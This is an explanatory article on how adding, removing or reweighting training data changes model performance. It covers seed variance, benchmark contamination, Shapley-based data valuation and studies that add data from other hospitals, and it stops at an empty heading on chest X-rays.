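# How changes in training data affect model performance, and why the effect of added data is hard to predict

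## What it means for data to cause a performance gain

Machine-learning models learn from examples, such as labelled photographs, web text and worked solutions to exercises. A developer can try to improve a model by redesigning it, training it for longer or changing the examples, and changing the examples now takes up a large part of the work. Engineers choose sources, filter out poor material, delete duplicates and decide how much of each source to use. Together, these choices make up a *data recipe*. A *data intervention* is a deliberate change to a training set, such as adding, removing, reweighting, replacing or rewriting examples. To find out whether an intervention helped, one can train a model on the original data and another on the changed data, then compare the two, but this comparison is harder to get right than it looks.

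### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the model on examples and computes a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the right ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The program then computes the *gradient*, which measures how the loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly, and adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each adjustment is called a training step and usually uses a batch of examples. The *learning rate* sets the size of the adjustment. It is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that people choose and the model doesn't learn in training.

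Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. Developers judge the result with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark gives an unbiased score only if its questions were not used in training. According to MIT's lecture notes *Data-centric Evaluation of ML Models*, they must not be used for any other modelling decision either, including the choice of hyperparameters.

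### Data-centric AI

For decades most research took the dataset as given and tried to build the best model for it. In 2021 the computer scientist Andrew Ng, head of the computer-vision company Landing AI, began to campaign for keeping the code fixed and improving the data instead, an approach called *data-centric AI*. In a keynote that October, *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng* (2021), he dated the campaign's public beginning to a talk he had given on 24 March. His main example was a steel plant whose system for spotting defects was right 76 per cent of the time. Several teams adjusted the model for months without improving the result. One of Ng's engineers worked on the data instead and raised accuracy above 90 per cent in about two weeks, partly by noticing that two people had drawn boxes around the same kind of flaw by different conventions.

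Ng also announced a competition in The Batch's *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!*. According to one winning team's account, *How We Won the First Data-centric AI Competition*, entrants received a fixed model and 1,500 handwritten Roman numerals, and could change the dataset as they liked up to a limit of 10,000 images. Many data-centric methods were older than the term. Zha, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, point out that researchers had studied feature selection for decades, and they treat work on data and models as complementary.

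In the steel plant's story, as in most claims about data, somebody changed the data and the score went up. Because the code stayed fixed, the change in data is a plausible cause, but making a stronger claim requires defining the effect of that change.

### The counterfactual effect

The *counterfactual effect* of an intervention on the training data is the difference between the model trained with it and the model that would have resulted without it, and usually only one of these models exists.

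Chance complicates this. A random number generator sets the model's starting parameters and shuffles the examples, and the *seed*, the number that starts the generator, determines what comes out. Different seeds turn the same data into somewhat different models. This *run-to-run variation* means that one pair of models cannot settle the matter, so the definition compares averages. Write $A(D, s)$ for the model that training procedure $A$ produces from data $D$ with seed $s$, and $M$ for the chosen metric. The effect of changing $D$ into $D'$ is

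$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_s\big[M(A(D', s))\big] - \mathbb{E}_s\big[M(A(D, s))\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over seeds.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of a single example in essentially this way. They add that the number is meaningless unless one specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make and the training process that follows. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) likewise defines the value of a whole training set as the expected performance of a model trained on it, averaged over the randomness of training, and warns that estimating this value reliably may require repeated retraining.

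We can attribute $\Delta$ to the data only if $A$ and $M$ are the same on both sides of the comparison. This means using the same model, starting weights, number of training steps, hyperparameters, and evaluation, including the prompt wording and the rule for extracting an answer.

### "We added 10,000 maths problems and the score rose"

Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 questions with answers, and the model scores 60 per cent on a mathematics benchmark. The team then adds 10,000 maths problems to the data and trains again from the same starting model, which now scores 63 per cent. The team can truthfully report that the score rose after it added the problems, but this leaves open what caused the rise.

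The second model may have done better simply because it trained for longer. If each step uses 32 examples and training passes through the data once, the first run took 3,125 steps and the second about 3,440. Perhaps 10,000 more examples of any decent sort would have helped as much. Many training runs also lower the learning rate gradually towards the end, so a longer run differs from a shorter one in learning rate at almost every step. The team could give both runs the same number of steps, but the maths problems would then replace some of the older material, and the result would depend on what they replaced. Or it could give the first run 10,000 more examples from its existing sources, which would compare adding maths problems with adding more data of the same kind. Both experiments are fair, but their results may differ.

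An engineer may also have changed the learning rate between the runs, and a small change can decide which dataset looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of DCLM. The original gave a better loss and benchmark average at the lower of two similar learning rates, but the stricter version was better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

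Holding the learning rate fixed would remove that confusion, but Wang and colleagues think it is the wrong comparison. Developers of large models tune the hyperparameters to the data they have chosen, so each dataset should be judged at its own best settings. This seems right for anyone choosing data for a real training run. The search for good settings then becomes part of $A$ and has to be equally thorough for both datasets. If a team tunes only the second run, the difference it measures includes the effect of tuning as well as the effect of the data.

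The new problems may also include the test questions. In that case the added data did cause the higher score, in the full counterfactual sense, but it is a mistake to read the score as mathematical skill. The distortion can be large. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples with one fine-tuned on about 13,700, made up of 10,000 clean examples and six benchmarks repeated three times. The contaminated model averaged 53.3 per cent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 per cent for the clean one.

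Deleting exact copies of test questions does not solve this problem. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public data, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a programming benchmark, and no standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5 per cent of such items. They then fine-tuned models on data that included reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at their estimate of the natural rate, about 4 items in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no reworded version in the added data. In a separate test, training on text that only resembled the benchmark barely changed the score. So a team can keep every question it tests on out of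 the training set and still get a gain that does not carry over to mathematics in general.

The three-point gain may also be due to chance. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks building new datasets because the benchmark scores would not improve. They then retrained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This spread of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data they had been interpreting. The margin of error implied by a benchmark of 1,000 questions, ±3.4 points here, would not have revealed the problem, because it reflects the choice of questions and leaves out the variation between training runs. They calculated that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each dataset, and detecting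 an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The calculation is rough because it rests on only three runs, and in one of them the model failed to give its answer in the requested form 41 per cent of the time.

Other measurements vary far less. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports results from running the last tenth of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's pretraining three times from the same checkpoint, on different text each time. The resulting models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 across ten benchmarks, though scores on single benchmarks differed by more than a point. Because the models shared most of their training, these results understate the variation between fully separate runs.

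Using the same seed for both datasets does not remove chance differences between the runs, because changing the data also changes the order of the examples. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), varying only the order produced nearly as much spread in the final loss as varying the order and the starting parameters together (standard deviations of 0.0072 and 0.0082). Repeating the runs helps separate the effect of the data from chance. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a tool for cleaning web text, reports five pretraining runs on its own corpus and five on a rival one, all with 400-million-parameter models. The mean scores were 0.154 and 0.142, and the worst run on the first corpus beat the best run on the second, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference at that scale.

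### Adding, removing, reweighting and replacing

If the gain survives after the team repeats its runs, matches the steps and checks for test questions, the team has learned the effect of one intervention. The effects of other interventions on the same problems are separate questions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) writes out several of them. Let $f$ be the metric and $\theta$ the trained parameters.

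| Intervention | Quantity | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Adding $z$ | $f(\theta_{+z}) - f(\theta)$ | What would further problems do? |
| Removing $z$ | $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$ | What would the model lose without these problems? |
| Reweighting $z$ | $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ | What if these problems counted slightly more, with weight $1+\varepsilon$? |
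| Replacing mixture $w$ by $w'$ | $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$ | What if maths took the place of something else? |

Adding an example to a set and then removing it involves comparing the same two sets. In practice, additions and removals involve different comparisons, because a team removes data that its set contains and adds data that the set lacks. Reweighting, as the table uses the term, is the rate of change for a very small adjustment in weight, and that rate may not hold when the weight doubles or falls to zero. The effect of a replacement depends as much on the data removed as on the data added, so Matlin and colleagues count the replacement data and the training budget as part of the claim.

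These differences are large enough to change which examples look important. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on small pictures of clothing, a case where training has a single best solution and the effects can be computed accurately. They ranked the training examples twice, by the effect of removing each one and by the effect of giving it extra weight. The two rankings differed, and approximation error was not the reason.

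### What data did and what more of it would do

The effect that data had on a finished model can also differ from the effect of adding more data like it. The 10,000 problems may have taught the model a great deal, while another 10,000 like them may add almost nothing because the model can already do what they teach. Data can also become more useful as a model learns, since proofs may be useless to a model that cannot yet do algebra and valuable once it can. Matlin and colleagues therefore write the value of a data change $a$ as $\Delta_f(a \mid \theta_t, w, B_t)$, which depends on the current state of the model $\theta_t$, the mixture $w$ it is training on and the remaining budget $B_t$. On this account, a developer cannot decide what data to buy next from a list of the most influential past examples alone.

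Even the past contribution depends on when one measures it. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured directly what most researchers can only estimate. They pretrained 32 small language models, four versions for each of eight seeds. Versions with the same seed were bit-for-bit identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one row of text in a batch of 256 differed. In two of the four versions, that row contained a passage of ordinary prose, a different one in each. Fifty steps later, models trained on a passage gave it roughly 4 per cent more probability per token than models that were not, for every seed. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. The final test could have detected an effect of the original size for only one of the two passages, so the fading is well established only for that one.

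### The price of knowing

Measuring the counterfactual effect properly therefore requires several complete training runs on each version of the data. This is feasible for small models. For the largest ones, Wang and colleagues call even one full run per candidate recipe prohibitively expensive. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) describes developers who choose their data based on small experiments and hope the result holds at full size.

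The substitutes include proxy models, which are small models trained to predict which data will suit a large one, and influence functions, which use gradients and curvature to estimate how reweighting an example would change a trained model. Data Shapley scores an example by averaging the change in performance from adding it to many different subsets of the other data. Each method takes less compute than retraining the full-scale model on every candidate dataset. They should be judged by whether they can predict $\Delta$ before the full training run, for a change that a developer might really make.

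## Why the value of an example depends on the other data

The effect of adding a source of data depends on what else the model trains on, so a source has no single value. Methods of *data valuation* nevertheless assign each example or source one number for its contribution to performance, usually by averaging over many possible sets of other data. Ranking all the available data by these numbers and keeping the top of the list may not produce a good training set, because the result depends on how the selected data work in combination, and separate values leave out most of that information.

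### Leave-one-out and Data Shapley

Let $N$ be a collection of $n$ items of data, where an item may be one example or a whole source. For any subset $S$ of $N$, the *utility function* $U$ gives the performance $U(S)$ of a model trained on $S$, such as its accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The *marginal contribution* of item $i$ to $S$ is $U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)$.

The simplest valuation is the *leave-one-out effect*:

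$$\phi_i^{\text{loo}} = U(N) - U(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The leave-one-out value of item $i$ is the effect of removing only that item from the full set. This measure undervalues redundant examples. If the set contains two copies of a useful example, removing either copy changes nothing, so both get a value of zero, even though removing both would hurt performance.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the gains of a joint venture among its partners. Two groups applied it to training data in 2019, treating the items as partners and the model's performance as the gain: Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, who named the result Data Shapley, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. The value of item $i$ is

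$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S)\big].$$

The binomial coefficient averages the item's marginal contributions over all sets of the same size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the sizes. Jia and colleagues also describe the Shapley value in terms of adding the items one at a time. An item's value is the improvement it brings to the data already there, averaged over all possible orders. Two copies of the same example now share the credit, because each is added before the other in half of the orders.

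Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- An item that never changes performance gets nothing.
- Two items that would make the same difference to every set get the same value.
- If a score is the sum of two other scores, an item's value for it is the sum of its values for those two.
- The values of all the items add up to the performance of the model trained on everything.

The last condition matters when partners have money to divide. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) argues that machine learning does not need it, because doubling every value would change their sum but not their ranking. The conditions describe a fair division of credit, and none of them requires the items with the highest values to make a good training set together.

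The values also belong to a particular setting, as Ghorbani and Zou stress, and may not hold in another. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, give the example of a seller who finds that an example is valuable within the seller's own dataset and charges a high price for it. The buyer has different data, perhaps much less of it, and nothing guarantees that the example is worth as much there. They propose to value an example $z$ by its expected marginal contribution to a random dataset:

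$$\nu(z) = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,S}\big[U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\big],$$

where $k$ is a random whole number from 1 to $m$ and $S$ consists of $k-1$ random draws from the distribution that the data come from. Buyer and seller can agree on this number if their data come from similar distributions. It is still an average, though, and does not reflect what one particular buyer already owns.

### What the values cost to compute

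Computing an exact Shapley value requires training a model on every subset $S$ of the data to find $U(S)$. Twenty sources have about a million subsets, and 1,000 examples have more than $10^{300}$.

Researchers therefore sample random orders of the data. Ghorbani and Zou's truncated Monte Carlo procedure puts the items in a random order, trains a model on the first item, then on the first two, and so on, and records how much each added item changes the score. It repeats this with new orders and averages the changes for each item. Items late in an order usually change the score very little, so once the score is within a chosen tolerance of the full set's score, the procedure stops processing that order and counts the remaining items' contributions as zero.

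Sampling $T$ orders takes at most $Tn$ training runs instead of $2^n$. With 1,000 examples and 500 orders, that is up to half a million runs, which is feasible for a simple classifier but not for a large language model. Jia and colleagues show that the number of runs needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows as $n^2 \log n$ under this kind of sampling. They reduce it to $n(\log n)^2$ by training on random groups of items and calculating the values from the groups' scores. Gradient-based approximations avoid retraining, and some compute Shapley values during a single training run.

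### Two cases with the same values

Even with exact values, a developer may be unable to choose which data to use. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three data sources and a test in three equal parts, A, B and C. A model gets a part right if its training data cover that part.

In the separate case, each source covers a different part, so the utility is the number of sources divided by three. In the overlapping case, sources 1 and 2 each cover parts A and B, and source 3 covers part C.

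| Training set | Utility, separate case | Utility, overlapping case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {2} | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| {3} | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| {1, 2} | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| {1, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {2, 3} | 2/3 | 1 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 |

In the separate case, every source adds 1/3 to any set, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. In the overlapping case, the three sources can arrive in six orders. Source 1 comes before source 2 in three of them and adds 2/3 each time, whether or not source 3 is already there. In the other three orders it adds nothing, so its Shapley value is $(3 \times \tfrac{2}{3})/6 = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Source 2 has the same value by symmetry. Source 3 adds 1/3 in all six orders, so its value is also 1/3.

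Suppose the developer can afford only two sources. In the separate case, every pair is equally good. In the overlapping case, sources 1 and 3 together cover the whole test, while sources 1 and 2 cover only two thirds of it. A developer who knows only that each source has a value of 1/3 cannot tell which case applies. If the sources do overlap, picking a pair at random carries a one-in-three chance of paying for the same material twice.

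Leave-one-out values differ between the two cases. They are 1/3 for every source in the separate case, and 0, 0 and 1/3 in the overlapping case, where sources 1 and 2 can replace each other. Choosing the two sources with the highest values gives source 3 and one of the others, which is the best pair. But a developer who could use only one source would pick source 3, the worst of the three on its own, and one who removed both sources with a value of zero would lose two thirds of the score.

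### Giving some set sizes more weight

Leave-one-out considers only an item's contribution to the largest possible set, whereas Data Shapley gives every set size equal weight. One can also choose something in between. Write $\bar\Delta_i(s)$ for the average marginal contribution of item $i$ to sets of $s$ other items. A *semivalue* is any weighted average

$$\phi_i = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s \, \bar\Delta_i(s), \qquad w_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} w_s = 1.$$

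Semivalues keep Shapley's other conditions but need not add up to the total performance. In the overlapping case, source 1 contributes 2/3 to the empty set, 1/3 on average to sets of one other source, and nothing to the set of two. Source 3 contributes 1/3 every time. Different weights therefore give different values, and sometimes different rankings:

| Valuation | Weights on sets of 0, 1 and 2 others | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
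|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Data Shapley | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Beta(4,1) Shapley | 2/3, 4/15, 1/15 | 8/15 | 8/15 | 1/3 |

Kwon and Zou introduced Beta Shapley, in which two parameters set the weights given to sets of different sizes. Beta(1,1) is ordinary Data Shapley, and raising the first parameter shifts weight towards small sets. They did this because an example's average effect shrinks as the set around it grows, while the noise in the estimate increases. When they flipped a tenth of the labels in datasets of 200 examples, the contributions of correct and mislabelled examples differed clearly in small sets but were indistinguishable in sets of more than 150.

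They also used the values to choose a quarter of the data in each of 15 datasets and trained a simple classifier on each selection. Average accuracy was 75.7 per cent with Beta(4,1), 74.9 with Data Shapley, 72.2 with random selection and 56.4 with leave-one-out. Before deleting one example from the full set, a developer would want to know its leave-one-out effect. But that effect was a poor guide to choosing a set a quarter of the size, where the other data are quite different. The individual effects were also so small that noise could easily hide them.

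*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) examined another source of noise, run-to-run variation, by valuing pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, five times with different random seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) of 0.038 for Data Shapley and 0.001 for leave-one-out. Averaging over seeds would multiply an already very large amount of computation.

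They looked instead for the semivalue whose rankings best withstand errors in the measured performance, and chose the Banzhaf value, an old idea from the study of voting. It gives every subset equal weight, so in a large collection it mostly reflects subsets of about half the data. They prove that no other semivalue tolerates a larger error before reversing the order of two items that differ clearly in usefulness. This makes the ranking more repeatable, but it does not address overlap between sources. Data Banzhaf gives every source a value of 1/3 in both of the three-source cases.

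### Why a cleverer reading of the values does not help

Wang and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the utility function, no rule for choosing examples by their values can be relied on to beat guessing, whether it takes the highest values or does something more elaborate.

Consider a rule $h$ that takes the list of Shapley values and returns the probability of declaring that dataset $S_2$ is better than dataset $S_1$. Let $\text{TruePos}(h)$ be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all utility functions for which $S_2$ is better, and let $\text{TrueNeg}(h)$ be its lowest probability of being right over all those for which it is not. The theorem is that

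$$\text{TruePos}(h) + \text{TrueNeg}(h) \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the values altogether gives exactly 1.

The three sources show why. Given the values 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, a rule ranks {1, 3} above {1, 2} with some probability $p$. It is then right with probability $p$ in the overlapping case and $1-p$ in the separate case, so changing $p$ to improve its accuracy in one case reduces its accuracy in the other by the same amount.

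The same difficulty arises for any two different datasets other than the empty set and the full collection, because many utility functions give the same Shapley values. With 20 sources, a utility function consists of 1,048,575 numbers, one for each non-empty subset, and the Shapley formula reduces them to 20. Some changes to the utility function cancel out in the averaging. Suppose we add a bonus to every set that contains exactly one of sources 1 and 2. Adding the first of them to a set brings the bonus and adding the second removes it, so on average neither source's value changes. A bonus of 1/3 turns the separate case exactly into the overlapping case. Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to leave-one-out and Data Banzhaf, for which other pairs of utility functions give the same values.

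The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible utility functions, and real training may produce only the more orderly ones. It also assumes that the developer knows only the examples' values. A developer who estimated those values by sampling has also measured how well the model performs when trained on thousands of different subsets, and those measurements contain information about overlap between examples that averaging removes.

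### When choosing the highest values works

Shapley values can identify the best training examples when a collection mixes clean and corrupted data. Suppose the collection contains $k$ clean examples, and replacing a corrupted example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever else is in the training set. Wang and colleagues prove that the clean examples then have the $k$ highest Shapley values and form the best possible set of size $k$. If the developer can keep only fewer than $k$ examples, this result does not help in choosing among the clean ones.

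It does fit the early successes of Data Shapley, many of which involved bad data. Ghorbani and Zou flipped the labels of 600 of the 3,000 emails in a spam dataset and 100 of the 1,000 pictures in each of two image datasets. Checking the examples in order of Data Shapley value, lowest first, found the wrong labels sooner than checking them by leave-one-out value, which was little better than a random order for two of the three models. They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on 1,155 pictures from a web search, many of them probably irrelevant or mislabelled, and tested it on images taken by specialists. They valued the web pictures by how much they helped it classify the specialists' images, deleted those with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their value. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 29.6 to 37.8 per cent.

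Choosing the highest values also works when the utility function has the form

$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

with $f$ increasing. Wang and colleagues call this a *monotonically transformed modular function*. Each example has a fixed weight, and the total weight of a set determines its performance. Returns may diminish as the total grows, but no example's weight depends on its company. The items with the highest Shapley values then form the best set of every size. The separate case has this form, with a weight of 1/3 for each source. The overlapping case cannot have it: source 1 alone does better than source 3 alone, which requires $w_1 > w_3$, but {2, 3} does better than {1, 2}, which requires $w_3 > w_1$.

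Wang and colleagues estimated Shapley values for several datasets, using 40,000 utility measurements per dataset, and compared the highest-valued subsets with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. On the original data, the highest-valued examples did slightly better or slightly worse than the average random subset and much worse than the best random subset. As they flipped more labels, selection by value improved until it matched or beat the best random subset. They computed the values and scored the subsets on the same validation set, which should, if anything, have favoured Data Shapley.

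They also fitted a function of the form above to the measured utilities. Selection tended to work better when the fit was closer, so a poor fit to existing measurements can give a developer some warning that selection may fail. They recommend this check only for comparing datasets of different quality from the same domain.

### Data that are harmful alone and useful together

The result for corrupted data assumes that bad examples are bad regardless of what other data is in the training set. An experiment on pictures of cats and dogs shows that examples can look bad when judged by themselves and still be worth including.

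CIFAR-10 contains 10,000 training pictures of cats and dogs, and 2,000 more for testing. Train a neural network on a random tenth of the training pictures, and it reaches an accuracy of about 75 per cent. Run this network on the other 9,000 and pick out its most confident mistakes, about 1,500 pictures. Call these set B, and call the remaining 7,500 or so set A. New networks trained on these sets give the following results:

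| Training set | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| B alone | 37% |
| A alone | 86% |
| A and B | 91% |

A network trained on B alone does worse than guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time. B consists entirely of cats that the first network classified as dogs and dogs that it classified as cats, so the reverse of that network's rule fits B perfectly, and a new network trained on B learns roughly that reversed rule. When B is combined with A, which shows what most cats and dogs look like, the network learns the pictures in B as exceptions.

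The right value for B is not obvious. Suppose A and B are two sources and we start from the 50 per cent accuracy that guessing would give. B adds 5 points if it arrives second and takes away 13 if it arrives first, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −4. Yet a developer who discarded every source with a negative value would lose 5 points of accuracy. The sign also depends on a convention. Many papers count the performance without any data as zero, which would make B's value +21 even though the models are the same. For a developer who already has A, the relevant number is the 5 points that B adds, which here is also B's leave-one-out value.

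### Valuing data for one question at a time

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, accept that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values is sometimes no better than choosing at random. They attribute this to the use of accuracy as the score. Accuracy is an average over many test questions, so two examples with equal values may help with quite different questions. Their method, NASH, computes a separate set of Shapley values for each question. This requires no further training, because measuring accuracy already involves checking every answer.

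In the overlapping case, sources 1, 2 and 3 have values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for part A of the test, the same values for part B, and 0, 0 and 1 for part C. In the separate case, each source has a value of 1 for its own part and 0 for the others. Every source still averages 1/3 across the parts in both cases, but the values for individual parts show which sources overlap.

The method must then combine the questions without simply adding the values up, since that would bring back ordinary Data Shapley. For a candidate set $M$, let $\hat u_v(M)$ be the sum of its members' Shapley values for question $v$. NASH looks for the set of the required size that maximises

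$$\sum_v -\exp\!\big(-\lambda\, \hat u_v(M)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the user chooses. Because of the exponential, additional value on a question that the set already covers well counts for little, and value on a neglected question counts for a lot. With $\lambda = 2$, the overlapping pair {1, 2} scores −1.27 and the better pair {1, 3} scores −0.87. The pair {1, 3} wins for every positive $\lambda$, and in the separate case the two pairs tie, as they should. For larger collections the algorithm builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that raises the total most.

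The theory behind NASH assumes that, for any one test question, each training example is consistently either good or bad. Whatever the other data are, adding a good example can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse, and adding a bad example can only turn a right answer into a wrong one. Tian and colleagues prove that under this assumption, the sum of the values of a set's examples for a question predicts, with high probability, whether the model will answer it correctly. The assumption might hold even for the cats and dogs, because the pictures in B could help with odd-looking animals and hurt with typical ones both with and without A, but overall accuracy can't show whether they do.

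They tested the assumption on a dataset of wind measurements with a simple classifier, sampling 10,000 marginal contributions for each pair of training example and question. For the median training example, 0.025 per cent of contributions violated the assumption, and for the worst one 0.16 per cent. These low rates are weaker evidence for the assumption than they appear, because adding one example to a set rarely changes any given answer, so violations would be rare even if a fair share of the changes went the wrong way. The rate among additions that did change an answer would be more informative.

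In their main experiments, NASH chose better subsets than both random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every size tested. The experiments included simple classifiers and regressions, and the fine-tuning of two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on tasks such as judging film reviews. Data Shapley was sometimes worse than random selection. It improved when the researchers flipped some of the labels, as expected from the earlier theory, but NASH still did better. Tian and colleagues plot the gains without giving accuracy figures, and the plots show accuracy on the validation questions. Since NASH uses the values for individual validation questions to select its data, some of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

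NASH also requires the Shapley values to be computed first, which takes a lot of computation. For the simple classifiers, with 200 training examples and 500 random orders, this took up to 100,000 training runs per dataset. For the language models, the researchers replaced retraining with a mathematical approximation of fine-tuning, and even then the largest collection had 25,000 sentences. NASH also chooses only among examples whose values have already been computed, so a developer considering a new source would have to obtain at least a sample of it and measure what it adds to the data already in use.

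## Experiments that add data from another source

A single hospital often has too few records to train a good model, but another hospital's records come from different patients, machines and routines, so adding them may not help. Two studies compared models trained with and without a second hospital's data for many pairs of hospitals, and in both the added data sometimes made the model worse.

### Intensive-care records from twelve hospitals

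In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used eICU, a database of American intensive-care stays, to study 24-hour mortality prediction, in which a model predicts from a patient's record whether the patient will die. They took 1,500 stays for training and 400 for testing from each of the 12 largest hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived (guessing gives 0.5).

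For each hospital, one model was trained on the hospital's own data and another on that data plus data from one other hospital. Both were tested on the first hospital's patients. With logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. The loss may be due to chance, since most of these hospitals had only 20 to 40 deaths among 400 test patients (a death rate of 5 to 10 per cent).

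Larger losses appeared when they added three hospitals. To choose them, Shen and colleagues needed a cheap measure of how much two hospitals differ. They trained a classifier to tell the two hospitals' records apart and took the average probability it gave that a candidate hospital's records came from there. A value near 0.5 means that the records look alike, and a value near 1 means that they are easy to distinguish. They used up a hospital's own data first, then added the three closest hospitals one after another, or the three most distant. A third option was a mixture of the same size from all the other hospitals. Logistic regression gave these results at hospital 199:

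| Training data | AUC at hospital 199 |
|---|---|
| Its own stays | 0.842 |
| Plus the closest three (300, 458, 167) | 0.855 |
| Plus the most distant three (73, 252, 443) | 0.826 |
| Plus a mixture of all the others | 0.842 |

Adding data from the three most distant hospitals gave the model four times as much data but made it perform worse. At hospital 443, however, even data from the three most distant hospitals slightly helped another model, an LSTM (a type of neural network).

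The distance measure only weakly predicts how another hospital's data will affect a given hospital's model. Across all pairs of hospitals, its correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. That correlation is also for replacing a hospital's own training data with another hospital's, and the effect of replacing data had a correlation of 0.47 with the effect of adding the same data. Differences in patients' age, sex, race and death rates were not statistically significant predictors of the change. The distance measure needs few records, since scores computed from 100 records per comparison agreed closely with scores from 2,000. A hospital could therefore use a small sample to rule out the least similar partners, but it would still have to train a model to learn whether data from a moderately similar one helps.

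### A larger sample against a shift in distribution

Shen and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off. More examples reduce the error that comes from having seen too few cases. If they come from a different population, however, they also move the training data away from the patients the model will serve, which is called a *distribution shift*. Let $\delta$ measure the distance of a dataset from the test population, and suppose a hospital has $n_1$ records of its own and fills the training set up to $n$ with another hospital's. If distances combined in simple proportion, the distance of the whole training set would be

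$$\delta_{\text{train}} = \frac{n_1}{n}\,\delta_{\text{own}} + \Big(1 - \frac{n_1}{n}\Big)\,\delta_{\text{other}}.$$

As $n$ grows, the distance moves from that of the hospital's own data towards that of the other hospital's data. Real measures of distance do not combine so simply, but Shen and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of them, the distance of the combined data still rises when the new source is far enough from the test population. An earlier theorem shows that the test error is at most the sum of the training error, the distance and a constant. A greater distance therefore allows a larger error but does not guarantee one, so the theory cannot be used to predict whether adding the data will raise or lower the error.

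Shen and colleagues separated the effect of adding data from the effect of changing its mix, using US census data to predict the income level of people in South Dakota. When they trained on 4,000 South Dakotans and then added 12,000 Californians, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five types of model. When they instead started with 4,000 records, one quarter from South Dakota and three quarters from California, and increased the total to 16,000 in the same proportions, accuracy rose steadily. Both series end with the same mix of 16,000 records, which gives lower accuracy than 4,000 South Dakotans alone but higher accuracy than 4,000 records of the mix.

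The effect of adding data depends on the test set as much as on the starting point. When the test set included people from both South Dakota and California, adding the Californian data improved accuracy. Distance was a poor guide to which state's data to add. Data from Louisiana helped as much as a mixture of data from states near South Dakota, such as Nebraska and Iowa.

### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

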